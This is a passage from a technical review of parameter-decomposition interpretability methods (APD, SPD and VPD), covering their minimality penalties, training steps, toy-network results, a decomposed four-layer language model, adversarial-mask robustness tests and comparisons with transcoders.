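Bushnaq and colleagues take their example from a theoretical construction called ping pong superposition. It fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers 21 neurons wide, with only one circuit active at a time. The circuits form groups of eight that share either the neurons they read from or the neurons they write to, so each group adds up to a single rank-one matrix. Every input then needs one rank-one component, whether the decomposition has 64 components or 8. The eight groups even get a lower bit count under APD's formula, because identifying the active component takes three bits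 instead of six.

Something similar seems to happen in practice. Some VPD decompositions contained subcomponents that appeared to do two unrelated jobs, one when the input pointed strongly along the direction the subcomponent reads and another when it pointed strongly the opposite way.

VPD therefore adds a penalty on how often a subcomponent is needed. If its causal importance is 1 at *n* positions in a batch of text and 0 everywhere else, the penalty is proportional to

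n · log₂(1 + n)

This grows slightly faster than *n*. A subcomponent that combines eight jobs and is needed 800 times scores about 7,700, whereas eight subcomponents that are each needed 100 times score about 5,300 in total. The importance penalty for minimality is the same in both cases.

Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this form largely by trial and error, but they also justify it by counting bits. Rounding a subcomponent's weights causes a small error each time the network uses it, so subcomponents used more often need more precise weights to keep the total error below a fixed limit. If the error grows with the square of the rounding, four times as many uses require one more bit per weight. If a description includes these weights on every use, its length then grows roughly as *n* log₂ *n*, where *n* is the number of uses.

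Such a description contains the subcomponents themselves, whereas APD's contains only their names and strengths. Including them would justify a penalty on rank, because a rank-two matrix takes about twice as many numbers to describe as a rank-one matrix. It would also make the penalty much larger. In a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, a rank-one piece at 8 bits per number takes 12,288 bits. Setting α to that figure raises the merging threshold to 99.9%, so almost nothing would merge.

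The frequency penalty can also split a piece that arguably should stay whole. Suppose a rank-one piece signals an open bracket whenever it reads a round, square or curly one, and the three kinds have perpendicular directions. This is algebraically the same as the eight circuits with a shared output, so the penalty is lower for three pieces than for one. The ablation condition does not prevent the split, because each piece outputs zero for the other two kinds of bracket. The penalty depends only on how often each piece is needed, and not on what the rest of the network does with the signal, which determines whether detecting an open bracket is one job or three.

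## How SPD applies the criteria, and what the experiments found

APD is hard to use on larger networks because it depends on k and on gradient attributions, and because its components are full-size, so 100 of them take 100 times as much memory as the network itself. In June 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced SPD, which doesn't use full-size components, k or attributions.

### One training step

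SPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents and can use more of them than the matrix's rank. They take up far less memory. The 38,912 subcomponents of the language model described below take about 121 million numbers, whereas the same number of full-size components would take more than a trillion. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the target network on an input and record the activations that enter each weight matrix.
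2. For each subcomponent, calculate how far those activations point along the direction it reads. A very small neural network, one per subcomponent, turns the result into a causal importance g between 0 and 1.
3. Draw a random number r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and set its strength, called its mask, to m = g + (1 − g)·r.
4. Rebuild the matrices from the masked subcomponents, run the network again and compare its output with the target's. Do this with all matrices masked together, and also with one matrix masked at a time.
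5. Adjust the subcomponents and the small networks to reduce the total loss:

L = L(faithfulness) + β₁ · L(all matrices masked) + β₂ · L(one matrix masked) + β₃ · Σ gᵖ

The faithfulness loss makes the subcomponents sum to the target's weights. The two reconstruction losses enforce the ablation condition by penalizing changes in the output under random combinations of partial ablations. The last term encourages minimality, since without it the small networks could set every g to 1 and never ablate anything. Simplicity no longer needs a loss because every subcomponent has the lowest possible rank and lies in a single matrix. However, this means that a mechanism with a higher rank, or one that spans several matrices, is split into several subcomponents that someone then has to regroup.

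A simple case shows how the penalty and the reconstruction loss balance. Suppose that removing a subcomponent shifts the output by s, that removing part of it shifts the output in proportion, and that the loss is the squared error. With a mask drawn evenly between g and 1, the average error is s²(1 − g)²/3. If p = 1 and β₁ = 1, and the one-matrix loss is left out, the total is lowest at

g = 1 − 3β₃/(2s²)

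or at zero if this is negative. With β₃ = 0.01, a subcomponent that shifts the output by 1 gets an importance of 0.985, and one that shifts it by 0.1 gets zero. So β₃ determines how large an effect has to be before it counts.

Causal importance differs slightly from causal dependence. Networks sometimes compensate for an ablation, with another part doing what the removed part did. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a subcomponent can then be causally important even though the output would survive its removal. Suppose A normally produces the answer and B produces it only when A is missing. Removing both destroys the answer, so at least one must count as important. But marking only A or only B as important satisfies the condition equally well and carries the same penalty, so SPD could mark B as important instead of A.

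### Shrinkage in the superposition models

Both methods recover the columns of W in the pentagon network and in a larger version with 40 features in 10 dimensions. The table compares each column with the component that matches it best. A direction match of 1 means the two point the same way, and the size ratio is the component's length divided by the column's length.

| Network | Direction match, APD | Direction match, SPD | Size ratio, APD | Size ratio, SPD |
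|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |

APD's components point in the right directions but are too small. Its simplicity loss falls when an active component gets weaker, which encourages shrinkage. Since the components still sum to W, the missing tenth of each column in the smaller network must lie in other components. Braun and colleagues suspect that interference between features contributes to this, because each component learns a little of the other columns to reproduce the noise in the target's output.

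SPD avoids most of the shrinkage because it penalises g rather than the size of the weights, and g only limits how far a subcomponent may be ablated.

SPD also needed less tuning than APD. To get APD to work on the five-feature network, Braun and colleagues had to compute attributions from the components instead of from the target, a change that did not help elsewhere. SPD used five of its 20 available subcomponents for the five columns and left the other 15 close to zero.

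Bushnaq and colleagues then made the task harder by inserting an identity matrix between the compressing and expanding steps. In the smaller network this is the 2×2 identity, which was falsely decomposed earlier into four projections and a filler. SPD found five subcomponents for W and two for the identity, and the spare subcomponents were again near zero. In the larger network it found 40 for W and 10 for the identity. Many different pairs of rank-one matrices sum to the 2×2 identity, so its two subcomponents are meaningful only as a pair. APD failed to find the expected mechanisms in these networks.

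### One output matrix, two answers

The methods give different results for a network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. For each input x, the corresponding output should equal x + ReLU(x). If each neuron computed only one function, 50 functions would be left out. The trained network does better by spreading each function over several neurons, which Braun and colleagues call compressed computation.

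APD found a component for each function. To test them, Braun and colleagues switched off a random half of the components at a time. The output hardly changed when the components for the active inputs stayed on, but the error rose sharply when those components were switched off. Some components also partly computed a second function, so removing them caused errors when that function's input was active. Overall, the results support the decomposition, but switching off random halves is a much weaker test than switching off the worst combination.

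SPD and APD both split the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 pieces. APD also splits the matrix that carries the neurons' results to the output into about 100 pieces, but SPD finds 50 subcomponents there, which are active together on every input and so form one component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure which result to expect, but they now think APD's was wrong because k was poorly chosen.

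A geometric argument supports SPD's decomposition. If the output matrix had a separate piece for each function, each piece would have to output zero for the neuron activations produced by the other 99 functions. Those 99 activation patterns lie in a 50-dimensional space and generally span it, so no direction is perpendicular to all of them. The pentagon network has a ReLU that removes such interference, but no ReLU follows the output matrix here. The input matrix avoids this problem because it reads from 1,000 dimensions, enough for 100 independent directions.

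APD's bit count is nevertheless lower for the split. If we count only the output matrix and set α = 8, an input with one active function needs about 15 bits with 100 separate pieces, but 400 with a single component of rank 50. The ablation condition is the only reason to reject the split, and APD enforces it indirectly, through attributions and k. The two methods therefore give different results because they approximate the same criteria differently.

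SPD also split the output matrix into roughly one piece per function when β₃ was too high, though importances well below 1 and poor reconstruction made the error detectable. The 2026 paper attributes most of this splitting to a technical fault in SPD, which allowed masks to fall slightly below zero. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the splitting largely disappears once masks stay at or above zero.

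It is also unclear whether this network tests computation in superposition. Braun and colleagues chose the name compressed computation because they suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should. Bhagat, Heimersheim and colleagues studied the network in *Compressed computation is (probably) not computation in superposition* (2025). If they are right, separating the 100 functions is weaker evidence that the methods can untangle computation in superposition.

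When the network's neurons were spread over two or three layers, SPD again found a subcomponent in the input matrices for each function. The output matrices of all layers together formed one large component. APD had struggled with more than two layers. But SPD's results on these networks varied with the random seed, and in the two-layer network its subcomponents were slightly too strong, for reasons the authors don't understand.

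### From random to adversarial masks

Christensen applied SPD to larger networks in 2025. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, this work identified induction heads, which continue a pattern seen earlier in a text, in a transformer trained on a toy version of that task. It also decomposed one layer of the language model GPT-2 small. But nobody had measured whether such decompositions still reproduce the network's output under the worst ablations as well as under random ones.

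Random masks can easily miss a serious fault. If the output fails only when 20 particular unimportant subcomponents all fall below a tenth of their strength, a random draw will trigger the failure about once in 10²⁰ attempts. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a language model's decomposition on random masks alone, they found ablations that made the model's output worse than random.

VPD, which they developed at the interpretability company Goodfire and published in May 2026, therefore adds adversarial masks. An optimiser adjusts the values of r to make the output as wrong as possible, while the subcomponents are trained to withstand this. Restarting this search on every batch would take a lot of compute, so during training the optimiser carries its values over from one batch to the next and improves them three times per step. For evaluation, it starts again and must use one value of r per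 subcomponent for the whole batch.

VPD also replaces SPD's many small importance networks with one transformer that takes as input all the activations entering the target model's matrices, at every position in the text. Based on the dimensions given in the paper, this transformer has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain. The rule that determines when each subcomponent matters is therefore complex, even if the subcomponents themselves are simple.

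### A language model in pieces

The target was a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. VPD decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices (MLP layers are the ones between the attention layers) but not the matrices that turn words into activations and back. Of the 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 were live at the end of training, meaning their average importance exceeded one in a million. On average, 205 were active at each position in a text, or about nine per matrix, compared with a maximum possible rank of 768 for each matrix.

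The next table gives the model's average loss on new text with different subcomponents turned on. It leaves out the Δ-components, the leftover weights that make the components sum exactly to the original model's weights.

| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Share of training compute for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
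| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows the point in the target model's own training when it had the same loss. With only the active subcomponents, the model performs as it did about 12% of the way through training. The geometric mean of the probability it gives the correct next token is about a fifth lower than the full model's. The subcomponents that VPD marks as unimportant do matter collectively, since leaving them partly on lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.84. Bushnaq and colleagues could easily have trained the active subcomponents to score almost perfectly by themselves, but this would have rewarded decompositions that score well without reflecting how the model works.

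Adversarial masks are a much harder test. KL divergence measures how much the two models' predictions differ, and is zero when the predictions are identical.

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from target |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Setting all the weight matrices to zero gives about 67, so a sufficiently long search can nearly ruin the model by ablating only subcomponents that are supposed to be unimportant. Requiring complete robustness would be too strict, as the earlier example of interference shows. But this result is hard to explain as noise, because the search had to use the same masks across 128 texts of 512 tokens each, a restriction meant to expose systematic faults. The authors think much greater robustness is achievable.

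Their study of single predictions shows what goes wrong without adversarial masks. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search without adversarial masks keeps only six subcomponents for this prediction, and they raise the probability to 0.895. The six are easy to interpret, with one path carrying forward the information that "princess" is female and another detecting a verb that may be followed by a pronoun. But under adversarial masks, the probability drops below 0.0005. A search that includes adversarial masks keeps 150 subcomponents, and "her" then retains a probability of 0.443, which suggests that the six leave out most of what the model does to produce the word, even though they are enough to produce it.

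VPD's account of attention is more convincing. Many language models have a head that mostly attends to the previous token, and researchers usually attribute this behaviour to that head. VPD found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that together produce it in several heads, a mechanism that a decomposition into heads would have split up. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing other query subcomponents had almost no effect.

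The authors also edited the model by hand, changing the direction that one subcomponent writes so that emoticons would end in "o", the mouth of a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. With only ten examples, fine-tuning caused fewer side effects than the manual edit near the emoticons but more elsewhere. The authors chose this task because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons, so the result is weak evidence of how often such edits would work.

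### Putting the subcomponents back together

The SPD paper grouped subcomponents by eye, because the mechanisms in its toy networks were already known. VPD uses an algorithm based on description length. It treats a group as active whenever any of its members is, and adds up APD's bit count over all positions in a batch of text, with the number of groups in place of C. Every subcomponent starts in its own group, and the algorithm repeatedly merges two groups. It picks each merger at random from the few that give the lowest bit counts, so that an early choice doesn't commit it to a poor grouping. Once only one group remains, it goes back to the point where merging stopped reducing the bit count.

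One resulting component responds to opening angle brackets and has subcomponents in the attention layers of both layer 1 and layer 2. But the algorithm compares activity only at the same position in a text, so it could fail to group the query and key subcomponents of an induction head, which may be active at different positions. The paper mostly analyses individual subcomponents rather than grouped components, so the language model results provide little evidence about whether VPD can recover whole mechanisms of higher rank.

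### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once and measuring how much the loss rose. VPD raised the loss less for a given number of active pieces, under all three ways of counting them. But they had trained the transcoders to match each layer's activations and VPD to match the model's final output, so the comparison favoured VPD.

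Training the transcoders on the final output as well removed VPD's advantage. The best transcoders then raised the loss by only 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. But these transcoders had been trained on the original model's activations, and they raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5 when given activations that already contained errors from earlier replacements. Transcoders trained on activations with errors did badly on the original ones. VPD's result was about the same in both settings, which suggests that the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for particular errors, while VPD had stayed closer to the model's computation.

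VPD's subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the latents of ordinary transcoders, but only when importances below 0.1 were ignored. In the test, a language model saw several texts that activate a subcomponent and one that does not, and had to find the odd one out.

### Splitting and random seeds

The feature-splitting result is stronger. The authors ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the usual number of subcomponents. About 6,500 to 7,000 were live (active at least once per million tokens) in each run, and the loss and the number active per position stayed roughly constant. The ablation condition predicts this, and the authors saw the same pattern in every model they decomposed with SPD or VPD. By contrast, the number of live transcoder latents grew almost in proportion to the number available.

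For transcoders, 57% of the pieces in a small decomposition had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% for VPD. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because pieces from different VPD runs often don't match at all.

Five VPD runs that differed only in their random seeds produced similar numbers of subcomponents, but not the same ones. Bushnaq and colleagues paired each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run and measured how similar their directions were, with 1 meaning identical. The average was 0.52 for the directions that subcomponents read and 0.48 for those they write, compared with 0.13 before training. For whole rank-one matrices, it was 0.28. Transcoders trained on the final output scored about the same as VPD or somewhat worse, but ordinary single-layer transcoders scored 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may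 have many equally faithful decompositions, but poor convergence would produce the same disagreement, and these runs don't show which explanation is correct.
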